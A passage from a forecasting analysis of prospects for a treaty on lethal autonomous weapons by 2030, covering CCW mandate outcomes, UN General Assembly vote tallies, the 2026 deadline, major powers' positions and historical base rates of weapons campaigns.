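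Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That is close to right for Russia but overstated for the United States. Washington had asked for five years and a text that was non-binding from the start. It got the ten meeting days a year it wanted, but the report is due in two years and the mandate lists a binding protocol as a possible result. These concessions were minor because the United States kept its veto, which is enough to prevent a protocol, so they are only weak evidence that the American position has begun to shift.

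### What a forecaster learns

On the consensus route, the decision on legal form is now due at a meeting at the end of 2028, which leaves about two years of the forecast window. The 2027 annual meeting will receive a progress report and is very unlikely to do more.

The experts must then agree on a text and recommend that it become a protocol, and the parties must adopt it. Any one government can block each of these steps. If the parties had accepted Schialer's mandate, the group would have been working towards a draft protocol for the 2028 meeting, with its legal form already settled. Instead, the parties will at best have a text and a recommendation by then, and they may order another round of talks to turn the text into a protocol. At the present pace, that would mean 20 more days of talks in 2029 and 2030. The parties could still adopt the protocol at the last annual meeting before the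 deadline, but any delay would push the decision past 2030.

A further extension is more likely. In 2021, 2023 and 2026, many parties wanted negotiations and a few refused, and each time the parties renewed the expert group with a somewhat larger task and no commitment to a treaty. The majority showed in November that it prefers a weak mandate to none. The parties will face the same choice in 2028, when this mandate runs out.

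The mandate's effect on states' willingness to act outside the CCW is harder to judge. Belgium warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. That failure gives impatient governments a motive to pursue a treaty elsewhere, but a report due in 2028 gives cautious ones a reason to wait. If most wait, a treaty outside the convention would also have to be completed in roughly two years to exist by 2030.

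The earliest evidence will come from the March 2027 session. The parties never resolved the dispute over observers, and another fight over the agenda, like the one at the expert meeting of March 2022, would shorten an already short schedule. If the work does begin, the wording of the first draft will be better evidence than any speech. Some delegations refused the word "shall" in September 2026. If a 2027 draft used it for even a few duties, and those duties came through the August session intact, that would be the first sign in twelve years that the objectors might allow a binding text.

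## What do the General Assembly votes and the 2026 deadline tell a forecaster?

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in New York to call on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to start negotiating on autonomous weapons. Twenty-three days later, in Geneva, the parties dropped the word "negotiate" from their own decision. The General Assembly decides by majority and its resolutions are not binding, so the call could pass without the parties having to act on it. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give such majorities and the 2026 deadline for a treaty that Secretary-General António Guterres set in 2023.

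### Seven votes in four years

The Assembly has taken up a resolution on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Members vote on each text twice, in the First Committee and then in the full Assembly. The two counts differ mainly because some delegations miss one of the votes.

| Text | Body and date | For | Against | Abstaining | For, as share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/241 | First Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% |
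| Resolution 78/241 | Full Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 91% |
| Resolution 79/62 | First Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
| Resolution 79/62 | Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 90% |
| Resolution 80/57 | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% |
| Resolution 80/57 | Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 93% |
| 2026 draft | First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | 92% |

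The full Assembly's figures come from the roll calls for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and from the UN library's entry for its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The committee's 2023 figures come from a UN press release reprinted in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Its later figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and, for 2026, Løvold's newsletter report.

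The full Assembly usually reaches these drafts in early December. It had started by 4 December 2026, when the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported in *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) that the plenary had again adopted a Chinese resolution on international security. The vote on autonomous weapons has therefore either just taken place or is close. In the three earlier years, the number in favour changed by five to twelve votes between the committee and the Assembly, so a final count between about 150 and 175 would be neither surprising nor informative.

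### From a report to a call for negotiations

The requests grew more ambitious each year. In 2023 the Assembly only asked Guterres to collect governments' views and report back. In that resolution, its first on the subject, it stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons, "in particular" through the expert group in Geneva. It also acknowledged that new technologies might help to protect civilians in some circumstances. Even on this mild text, the committee held eleven separate votes on provisions before approving the whole. According to the United Nations record, one delegation told the committee that the draft was "one-sidedly and unjustifiably focused" on risks and that the work should stay in Geneva, under consensus. Japan replied to the Assembly's request for views in 2024, saying it did not want legally binding provisions.

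A 2024 General Assembly resolution from Austria and 27 co-sponsors provided for open informal consultations in New York in 2025. Campaigners had wanted the Assembly to launch negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots called the omission "extremely disappointing".

Every UN member could take part on equal terms in the consultations of 12 and 13 May 2025, an advantage over the CCW, to which some 65 members do not belong and whose meetings they can only observe. Nearly 100 states came, along with the ICRC and civil society groups, and discussed the legal, ethical, technical and security questions that experts in Geneva had been debating for years. Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. But the meeting had no power to adopt anything, and it ended without an agreed text.

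It did not become a second forum either. The Assembly's next resolution encouraged states to hold further exchanges, but its main request was for the CCW parties in Geneva to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly was willing to convene meetings, since on the same day it voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI in general, also in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* summarizes both decisions.

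Løvold reports that the 2026 draft calls on the CCW parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for these weapons. During the committee's debate, Egypt asked for negotiations with a fixed end date, and Norway asked for a mandate covering prohibitions and regulations. The draft's sentence includes neither. It also doesn't specify the kind of instrument, so a political declaration would satisfy it as well as a protocol would.

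Over these four years the share of votes in favour stayed between 90 and 93 per cent. This could mean that support is robust, since the request went from a report to negotiations and hardly any states stopped voting in favour. It could also mean that the sponsors strengthened the text only as far as they could without losing votes, by leaving out the legal form and directing every demand at a body where any opponent can block it. The second reading fits the Geneva result better, though the first is not wrong, since a government that disliked the idea of negotiations could easily have shown it by abstaining in October 2026, and only nine did.

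### Who voted against and who abstained

| Vote | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, 2023 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia | China, Iran, Israel, Madagascar, Niger, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, South Sudan, Syria, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Full Assembly, 2024 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | China, Estonia, Fiji, India, Iran, Israel, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Turkey, Ukraine |
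| Full Assembly, 2025 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
| First Committee, 2026 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Nine states |

Only Russia and Belarus have voted no every time. The largest change came from the United States, which voted yes in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and no in 2025 and 2026, under President Trump. The wording on autonomous weapons probably explains little of this change, because Washington also changed its vote on the related resolution on military AI in the same season. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the American delegation's explanation that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance. On 1 December 2025, 177 states also supported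 a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, and only the United States and Israel voted against it.

The United States voted yes on the earlier resolutions even though it had opposed negotiations on binding rules in 2021 and was promoting its own non-binding declaration in 2023. It could do so because those resolutions asked for a report and a consultation. A new administration in January 2029 might well go back to voting yes, but that alone would not mean it had accepted a treaty.

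China abstained in all three votes of the full Assembly and was not among the five states that voted against in committee in 2026. Abstaining in the General Assembly is the closest equivalent to letting a decision pass in Geneva, but it does not show what China would do if its consent were needed.

India moved in the opposite direction from the United States. It voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024, and either voted yes or did not vote in 2025. The 2025 resolution sent the work back to Geneva, which may explain the last change. India's delegates there were still asking for more deliberation in September 2026, so the change does not show that India now wants new law.

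A smaller shift took place among countries to Russia's west. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted yes in 2023 and abstained in 2024. Of the six, only Poland still abstained in 2025. Being close to Russia gives these governments a reason to want autonomous weapons of their own, and their changing votes suggest that their support for the resolution is not a firm commitment.

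### What a yes vote is worth

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument at the Review Conference, 65 fewer than had voted yes in New York. According to Automated Decision Research, only 76 states had said by September that they would negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft.

Some of the gap exists because dozens of the states that voted yes do not belong to the CCW, but membership does not explain all of it. Britain, Japan and South Korea voted yes in both 2023 and 2024, yet diplomats told Politico that all three resisted binding rules in November 2026. In Geneva, such states had to say whether the result should be legally binding, a choice they have not yet faced in a vote on an autonomous weapons resolution.

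Another resolution adopted on 1 December 2025 asked for more than the one on autonomous weapons and received 46 fewer votes in favour. The Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Britain and France voted against this resolution but not against the one on autonomous weapons. Nuclear policy also divides the Assembly for other reasons, so the stronger, more concrete demand doesn't explain the whole difference, but it surely explains part of it.

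States can also vote for a treaty without joining it. The annual resolution urging states to join the treaty that bans nuclear weapons won 119 votes that day, but the treaty had only 95 signatories and 74 parties. A vote for "an instrument" of unknown content is even weaker evidence that a state would join a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The votes do show that the opponents are few and that most governments see no downside to siding against them. That matters for the majority route, where willing states would go ahead without the objectors. Around 160 votes is the most support they could draw on, and the 98 is a better guide to the core.

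The General Assembly votes are very weak evidence that the consensus route will produce a treaty by 2030. The Assembly has produced the same majority every year while the parties in Geneva declined to negotiate, so such a majority is hardly more likely if a treaty is coming by 2030 than if it isn't. The number of states still voting yes would be much better evidence if the resolution included the words "legally binding" or asked the Assembly to convene a negotiating conference, as it did in December 2016 for the nuclear ban treaty.

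### A treaty by 2026

The *New Agenda for Peace*, a policy paper on international security that Guterres issued in July 2023, recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Read literally, the ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions. Using a weapon in breach of humanitarian law is already unlawful, so most of the new obligations would have come from the regulations.

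On 5 October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, repeated the 2026 deadline in a joint appeal. They asked political leaders to launch negotiations on a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and to conclude them by then. Concluding negotiations means agreeing on a text, so their target was roughly the event forecast here, adoption, but four years earlier. The treaty did not also have to be in force by 2026.

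States never adopted the 2026 deadline. The Assembly's resolution of December 2023 recognised the Secretary-General's "efforts" under the New Agenda for Peace but left out the year. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, world leaders promised to advance the talks with urgency and to develop an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase taken from the Geneva mandate. They again set no date for a treaty. The only formal link to 2026 was that the expert group's mandate ended that year.

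The appeals became more modest as the year went on. In August, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (Irish Times, 2026) reported a new call for action and a warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that in November Guterres asked the Review Conference by video to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. In 2023 he had wanted the negotiations finished by the end of 2026, but now he was asking for them to begin, and the parties would not agree even to that. The General Assembly can adopt treaties and is still meeting, but it has no negotiated text to adopt before the year ends.

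The parties will miss the 2026 deadline by a wide margin. If they decide at the end of 2028 to negotiate a protocol, they will start more than five years after Guterres asked them to. His timetable allowed nearly three and a half years from request to treaty, and the same span from the end of 2028 would run into 2032. The experts may have drafted much of the text before negotiations start, which would shorten the process, but they would need to have drafted most of it for the parties to finish by 2030.

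### Do official deadlines predict anything?

The 2026 target came from UN Secretary-General Guterres, who can neither open negotiations nor adopt their result. It reflected what he wanted, and perhaps what he thought would help, so a forecaster in 2023 would have been wrong to treat it as a prediction.

The number of states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft grew from 42 to 76 in the year before the Review Conference. The 2026 deadline may have encouraged this, but the expert group's mandate was due to expire at the same time, which alone would have pushed governments to state their positions. The record doesn't let us separate the two effects, though the expiring mandate seems the likelier cause because delegations had to decide what would replace it.

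Deadlines inside a mandate have a better record. The expert group delivered its elements in time for the Review Conference, as its mandate required, but partly by removing what its members disagreed about. There is good reason to expect a report in 2028, but much less reason to expect it to recommend a protocol, because under consensus a deadline puts pressure only on the states that want a result.

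A deadline is more credible when the person setting it can negotiate with willing governments and leave out the rest. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines by the end of the following year, and they did so in Ottawa fourteen months later. If a government set a similar deadline for autonomous weapons and offered to host the talks, that would deserve far more weight than anything the UN Secretary-General has said on the subject.

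### A new Secretary-General

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. He has been the most prominent advocate of a ban within the UN, and his successor may care less about the subject or spend less time on it. The successor needed the approval of the Security Council, where the United States and Russia can each veto a nominee. Both governments oppose a treaty, which makes an outspoken campaigner for one less likely to be chosen, although the Council approved Guterres twice.

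The Secretary-General has little formal power here. Under the CCW, the Secretary-General can call a conference on a new protocol only when the parties ask for one. The Assembly can ask for reports, and the secretariat services the meetings. A change of Secretary-General therefore changes the estimate very little on the consensus route. It might matter somewhat more on the majority route. A Secretary-General who openly welcomed talks outside the CCW would make it easier for hesitant governments to attend them, while one who urged patience until 2028 would give those governments a reason to stay away.

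## Which military powers would accept binding rules?

A government that dislikes a protocol can let the text pass and never join. On the consensus route, adoption by 2030 therefore depends on which powers would object.

Few governments oppose a treaty outright. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, who puts the number at about a dozen, including the United States, Israel and Russia. These governments could simply decline to join, but a rule that a hundred states have accepted also affects those that have not. India's delegate pointed to one such effect in September 2026, when he told the preparatory meeting that states should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies. Allies may also refuse to fight alongside forces that use a weapon they have banned, and lawyers may start to argue that the rule has become customary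 law, which can bind states that never signed. A government that expects to depend on autonomous weapons therefore has reason to stop the rule early.

### The argument that existing law suffices

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is enough, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On this view a treaty would either repeat duties that already apply to every weapon or add limits that nobody has shown to be necessary.

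The Red Cross replies that the law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons. Austria told the preparatory meeting that without common rules, states would develop "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that undermine the law. The American delegate partly conceded the point the same day when, according to the United Nations transcript, he named how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons as a topic that needed more time. If governments have not settled that after twelve years, the law is less clear than it would have to be for existing rules to suffice. But this is only a reason to write down a clarification, which Washington is willing to do if the text is not binding.

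Past practice counts against the American position. The law already forbade attackers to cause unnecessary suffering when states adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers in 1995, and the United States still joined it. The United States is now party to all five protocols of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as its delegate told the meeting.

Opponents also say that it is too early to legislate. In March 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating". States then had no agreed description of the weapons. They agreed one in September 2026, and the American delegate praised it as flexible and clear, so this objection is now much weaker. India makes a better version of the objection, which is that the technology is changing quickly and the rules have to keep pace. That is a reason to write a treaty that states can revise,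 as they revised the CCW's mines protocol in 1996.

The fear that rivals would cheat is harder to answer. The State Department warned in 2023 that a treaty would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that complied. Cheating would be hard to detect because autonomy is largely a matter of software. An inspector looking at two identical drones could not tell which one waits for a person to confirm the target. Supporters of a treaty answer that the CCW's rules on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons have no inspectors either. But armies never came to depend on blinding lasers, and some are starting to depend on autonomous drones. The objection is much weaker against a ban on unpredictable weapons, since a state gains little by secretly keeping a weapon that might hit its own troops.

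Finally, autonomy might make attacks more precise. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it already saw "big advantages" that could reduce the harm to civilians. Alexander Blanchard of the research institute SIPRI doubts it, arguing in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that battlefields are complex and that the technology by itself is unlikely to tell civilians from soldiers. Both claims are hard to test from outside an army, but the main proposals do not depend on who is right. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, and the ICRC's proposal is similar. Precision is a good argument against a total ban, but neither of them is asking for one. Both proposals would still allow, subject to restrictions, a drone that hits radars more accurately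 than a pilot could.

### What the battlefield rewards

Autonomy is attractive in Ukraine first because of jamming. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by radio, and the signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops low and comes within reach of the enemy's jammers. Engineers on both sides have written software that keeps the drone on a target after the pilot has marked it. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because a person chose the target. If the signal fails before the pilot has found a target, the drone is useless unless its software can also search for and choose one. Adding that ability may be a small step for the programmer, but it would make the drone the kind of weapon diplomats are arguing about.

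Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control but reduces the drones' range and manoeuvrability. Losing the signal therefore does not by itself force an army to let a weapon choose its own target. Blanchard lists other advantages of autonomous weapons that a cable does not provide. They can react faster, stay out longer and make up for a shortage of soldiers, and an army can afford to lose them if they are cheap.

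Reports from 2026 differ on how widely autonomous weapons have been used. Reuters wrote in November that armies had already used semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Blanchard wrote that autonomous weapons were causing daily casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Activists told the Associated Press, as ABC News reported, that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflict zones in "select instances" but had not been widely rolled out. Løvold cites an August 2026 New York Times report on civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine's military intelligence service, which is not a neutral source, said in 2025 that Russia was using a drone called the V2U that searches for and selects its own targets.

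The activists' account is probably closest to the truth, because they have a strong incentive to stress the scale of the problem but described it as limited. Software that guides a drone to a target chosen by its pilot seems to be routine, while drones that choose their own targets seem to be real but uncommon. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because an observer who finds a drone's wreckage usually cannot tell whether a person or software picked the target.

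Such use makes the states closest to the fighting less willing to accept limits. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Having just left a ban on a weapon with a terrible reputation, these governments are unlikely to rush into a new ban on one they may want to buy.

Civilian deaths drove the treaties against mines and cluster munitions, and the deaths in Ukraine could drive one against autonomous weapons. Mines went on killing for years after wars had ended, and surgeons and aid workers could count the victims. Deaths from autonomous drones are harder to document because they look like deaths from any other drone, and the attacker holds the proof that software chose the target. One thoroughly documented massacre could still change the politics quickly. Without one,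 the use of these weapons before 2030 will probably make states that are fighting, or expect to, more opposed to binding rules, and give other states a stronger motive to agree on a treaty without them.

### The United States

A 2012 US Defense Department directive, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some systems need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive prohibits no category of weapon, and the Pentagon can change it at any time. The United States wants an international text that likewise prohibits no category of weapon and leaves it free to change its policy.

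US diplomacy became more active in 2026. A senior diplomat told Reuters that the American position had hardened over six months, and two others said that Washington had formally approached at least six governments to win support for its view of the experts' draft (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). One of the diplomats took the approaches as a sign that the Americans wanted agreement. That is plausible, since a state that only wanted the talks to fail would not need to lobby for particular wording. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year and for subgroups on legal and technical questions. But in its November working paper, the US asked for no extra meeting days.

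The United States wants talks to continue and to produce a non-binding outcome. Democratic and Republican administrations have both held this position, though they voted differently at the UN in New York.

The new Congress will change little. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the agenda, but the campaign was about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress could write the Pentagon's rule on human judgment into the annual defence bill, which would make it harder for a later administration to drop. It cannot order the US delegation in Geneva to stop objecting, because the president conducts negotiations. Ratification requires two-thirds of the Senate, so a treaty would need many Republican votes even with a Democrat in the White House. This requirement affects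 whether the United States joins by 2030, but it hardly affects whether other states adopt a text.

The presidential election matters more, but it comes late. Americans vote on 7 November 2028, and the new president takes office on 20 January 2029. The CCW's annual meeting usually falls in November, so the outgoing administration will almost certainly instruct the delegation that decides on the experts' report in 2028. Its successor would instruct the delegations in 2029 and 2030. A Democratic president might allow a modest protocol, but the record since 2021 gives no reason to expect more.

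### Russia

Russia has been plainer in public than any other power. At the preparatory meeting, it said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. The day before, its delegate had complained that humanitarian concerns, "very often invented ones", were being used to justify bans on particular weapons, according to the United Nations transcript of 7 September.

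Russia has acted in line with its stated position. It spoke more often than any other state at the experts' March session, by Automated Decision Research's count, and in November it held out against negotiations until the other parties gave way. One reason for its resistance is that it is developing these weapons while it fights the war. Another is that the CCW suits it because it has a veto there. Russia calls the convention the best possible platform for the subject and any other forum counterproductive.

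Russia has joined several of the CCW's protocols, including the one on blinding lasers, so it does not reject weapons law altogether. A Russian government that wanted something in return might not veto a text that only restated existing duties. An end to the war would make this more likely, but it has no foreseeable date, unlike the next change of administration in Washington.

### China

China is often described as a supporter of a ban, and the description is misleading. In April 2018 its delegation told the expert group that it wanted a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to prohibit developing them. A position paper that China submitted the same month gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

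- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- they learn on their own and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

Almost no army would want the kind of weapon China described in 2018. A drone that hunts tanks along a stretch of front does not fit that description, since it attacks only tanks and its makers could easily give it a recall function. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the unacceptable category included only systems much like those in its 2018 description. A ban limited to that category would not cover the weapons now in use, including China's.

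Since then China has avoided commitment in both the General Assembly and Geneva. In September 2026 it told the preparatory meeting that it favoured new rules for emerging technologies, but the next day it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". In October a senior Chinese official called at the UN for stronger multilateral arms control, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). China's public statements are more favourable to new law than those of any other power discussed so far, but they include no proposed text or deadline.

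Løvold's account of the objections that weakened the November mandate names the United States and Russia but not China. This is weak evidence of Chinese support, because a state that shares the objectors' doubts can stay quiet and let them take the blame. China's real position will remain untested until both countries stop objecting. If they did, China would probably accept a protocol close to its own narrow definition and might well join it. In September it went along with the experts' broader description, but only in a text that creates no obligations.

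### What the United States and China told each other

The two governments have also discussed AI directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

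The most specific claim came from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put it in writing the same day.

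Before the Shenzhen understanding could become law, the two governments would have to write it down and define "involved." An officer who orders a drone to destroy any tank in a given area is involved in the decision, yet the drone is still an autonomous weapon. Read that way, the understanding permits nearly everything the Geneva talks are about. A binding agreement would also have to go through Congress, because a 1961 American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the government accepts militarily significant limits on its weapons.

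A bilateral accord between the United States and China would not count as a yes for this forecast, but it could matter if the two governments took their text to Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1971, when they tabled identical drafts of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty that December. Russia has so far objected alongside other states, and a shared American and Chinese text would leave it isolated. For now, the exchanges between the two leaders show that both are willing to endorse human control in general terms, which was already clear from the eleven principles of 2019.

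### India and Israel

India told the preparatory meeting that states live in "different security realities" and that parallel sets of rules should not emerge. Reuters lists India with Russia and Turkey among the supporters of the American position. India's main rivals are China and Pakistan, and Pakistan has long campaigned for binding rules. The 44 states for which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a working paper backing negotiations include Pakistan but not India. India's absence is easy to understand, since Pakistan is the neighbour it has fought most recently.

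India has joined all five CCW protocols, which the major powers negotiated by consensus, but not the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated without those powers. It would probably accept a protocol that China and Pakistan also accepted, and it is unlikely to block one alone.

Israel now votes with Washington and has an arms industry to protect. Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects, decades before the current wave of AI. China, India, South Korea and Turkey all bought it. The crew that launches a Harpy chooses a type of target, and the drone then finds and attacks it without further input, so it would very likely count as an autonomous weapon under the experts' description. Israel has declined to join the CCW's protocols on incendiary weapons and explosive remnants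 of war, but it did not stop other states from adopting them. It would join the United States in objecting to a protocol on autonomous weapons, and would probably drop its objection if the Americans did.

### Britain, France and Germany

Before the November conference, the three governments proposed negotiating an instrument that might or might not be binding, according to Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, quoted by Reuters. Their reasons for the compromise differ.

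France has held since 2021 that it will not build fully autonomous lethal weapons but may use partially autonomous ones under human command. It can accept a treaty that draws the line there. In September 2026 it said that the new mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards whatever commanded consensus. In 2025 France and Germany were among eleven European governments that produced a joint paper on the "human element", listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Of the powers discussed here, only France and Germany were among the 44 states ready to negotiate that year.

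Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain would therefore have to change little to meet the substance of a two-part treaty, but it objects to making the rules legally binding. At the preparatory meeting, its delegate spoke of preserving consensus and did not mention negotiations.

None of the three would oppose a protocol alone, and all of them would probably join one that the United States tolerated. It is less certain that they would join a treaty made without the United States. All three joined the mine ban and cluster munitions treaties over American objections, but they were not rearming against Russia then.

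### South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine

South Korea told the preparatory meeting that "all major states" must take part and that separate efforts would undermine the work. It faces a large North Korean army while its own supply of conscripts shrinks, which is the shortage Blanchard refers to. South Korea has never joined the mine ban treaty and depends on the United States for its defence. It will follow Washington in accepting or rejecting binding rules.

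Turkey is the country in the middle group most likely to object for its own reasons, and it went on record against a binding instrument in September. Its drone industry is an important exporter, and a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Turkey is a party to the mine ban, so it is not opposed to weapons treaties in general, and it might accept a text that did not restrict its exports.

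Ukraine has more at stake than any other country. In January 2023 its minister for digital transformation, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". In 2025 Ukraine moved to suspend its obligations under the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It has little reason to lose goodwill by blocking a protocol that many of its European supporters want, and no reason to join one while the war continues.

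### A judgement for each power

The table gives the most likely behaviour up to the end of 2030. The middle column assumes a CCW protocol that contains at least some new duties.

| Power | CCW protocol | Treaty made outside the CCW |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Would block until January 2029, then might let a modest text pass | Would stay out |
| Russia | Would block | Would stay out |
| China | Would not block alone; might join a narrow text | Would stay out |
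| India | Would not block alone; might join if China and Pakistan did | Would stay out |
| Israel | Would block alongside the United States | Would stay out |
| Britain | Would not block; might join | Would probably stay out |
| France and Germany | Would not block; might join | Might join |
| South Korea | Would not block alone; might join after the United States | Would stay out |
| Turkey | Might block | Would stay out |
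| Ukraine | Would not block; would stay out during the war | Would stay out |

These judgements are linked. Israel and South Korea follow the United States on this issue, and Britain would find it easier to agree if the Americans did. A different American policy after January 2029 could therefore remove several objections at once. Russia, and perhaps Turkey, would still have to be persuaded in less than two years. Turkey might agree in return for an exemption, but nobody has yet found anything that Russia wants more than the freedom to refuse binding rules.

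## How often do weapons campaigns end in a treaty, and how long do they take?

Since about 1990, ten campaigns have asked states, on humanitarian grounds, for new binding rules on weapons, not counting the campaign against autonomous weapons. Six of them ended in a treaty. The quickest of the six took a little over three years and the slowest a little over ten. The campaign against autonomous weapons started in April 2013 and is in its fourteenth year, so it has already run longer than any of the six that succeeded.

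These figures depend on which cases are included, and anyone who knows the outcomes could pick cases to suit a conclusion. The rule for inclusion therefore has to be set before the cases are chosen.

### Which campaigns count

A campaign counts if the Red Cross, a group of governments or a coalition of organisations spent at least three years asking for new, legally binding global rules on a kind of weapon, and argued mainly from the harm the weapon does to people. A campaign's length runs from when the demand became organised, usually with the launch of a coalition, to when states adopted a treaty or the campaign settled for something else. For campaigns that are still open, it runs to December 2026.

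This rule leaves out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which diplomats discussed from 1968 to 1992 for reasons at least as much strategic as humanitarian. It also leaves out the talks on biological weapons inspections that collapsed in 2001, because they were about enforcing an existing ban.

Small arms are harder to classify. A UN conference in July 2001 produced only a non-binding Programme of Action on the illicit trade in them, according to Woolcott's *Arms Trade Treaty*, a history by the Australian diplomat who presided over that treaty's final negotiations. The demand for binding rules continued in the campaign for the Arms Trade Treaty, which covers small arms, so listing the two campaigns separately would count one effort twice. Treating small arms as a separate failure would give six treaties in eleven campaigns.

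The list probably overstates how often campaigns succeed, because failures leave fewer records than treaties. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) describes Human Rights Watch and the ICRC as gatekeepers. Causes they adopted, such as small arms, tended to lead to talks, while causes they neglected did not. Some demands must have faded before anyone formed a coalition around them, so no list will include them.

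### The two treaties made by consensus

Sweden and Switzerland decided to seek a ban on blinding laser weapons at a Red Cross conference in 1986. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to refrain from certain dangerous military activities, including the use of such lasers. The ICRC took up the issue that year, held four expert meetings by 1991, and tried to persuade governments with medical and legal evidence instead of shaming them in public.

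The campaign to ban blinding laser weapons succeeded because its most important opponent, the United States, changed sides. The US government adopted a national policy of not using the weapons and became a leading supporter of a ban. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, while the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind permanently. The American version prevailed in a closed meeting, and the CCW parties adopted the protocol in October 1995. China, Russia and the United States joined it later.

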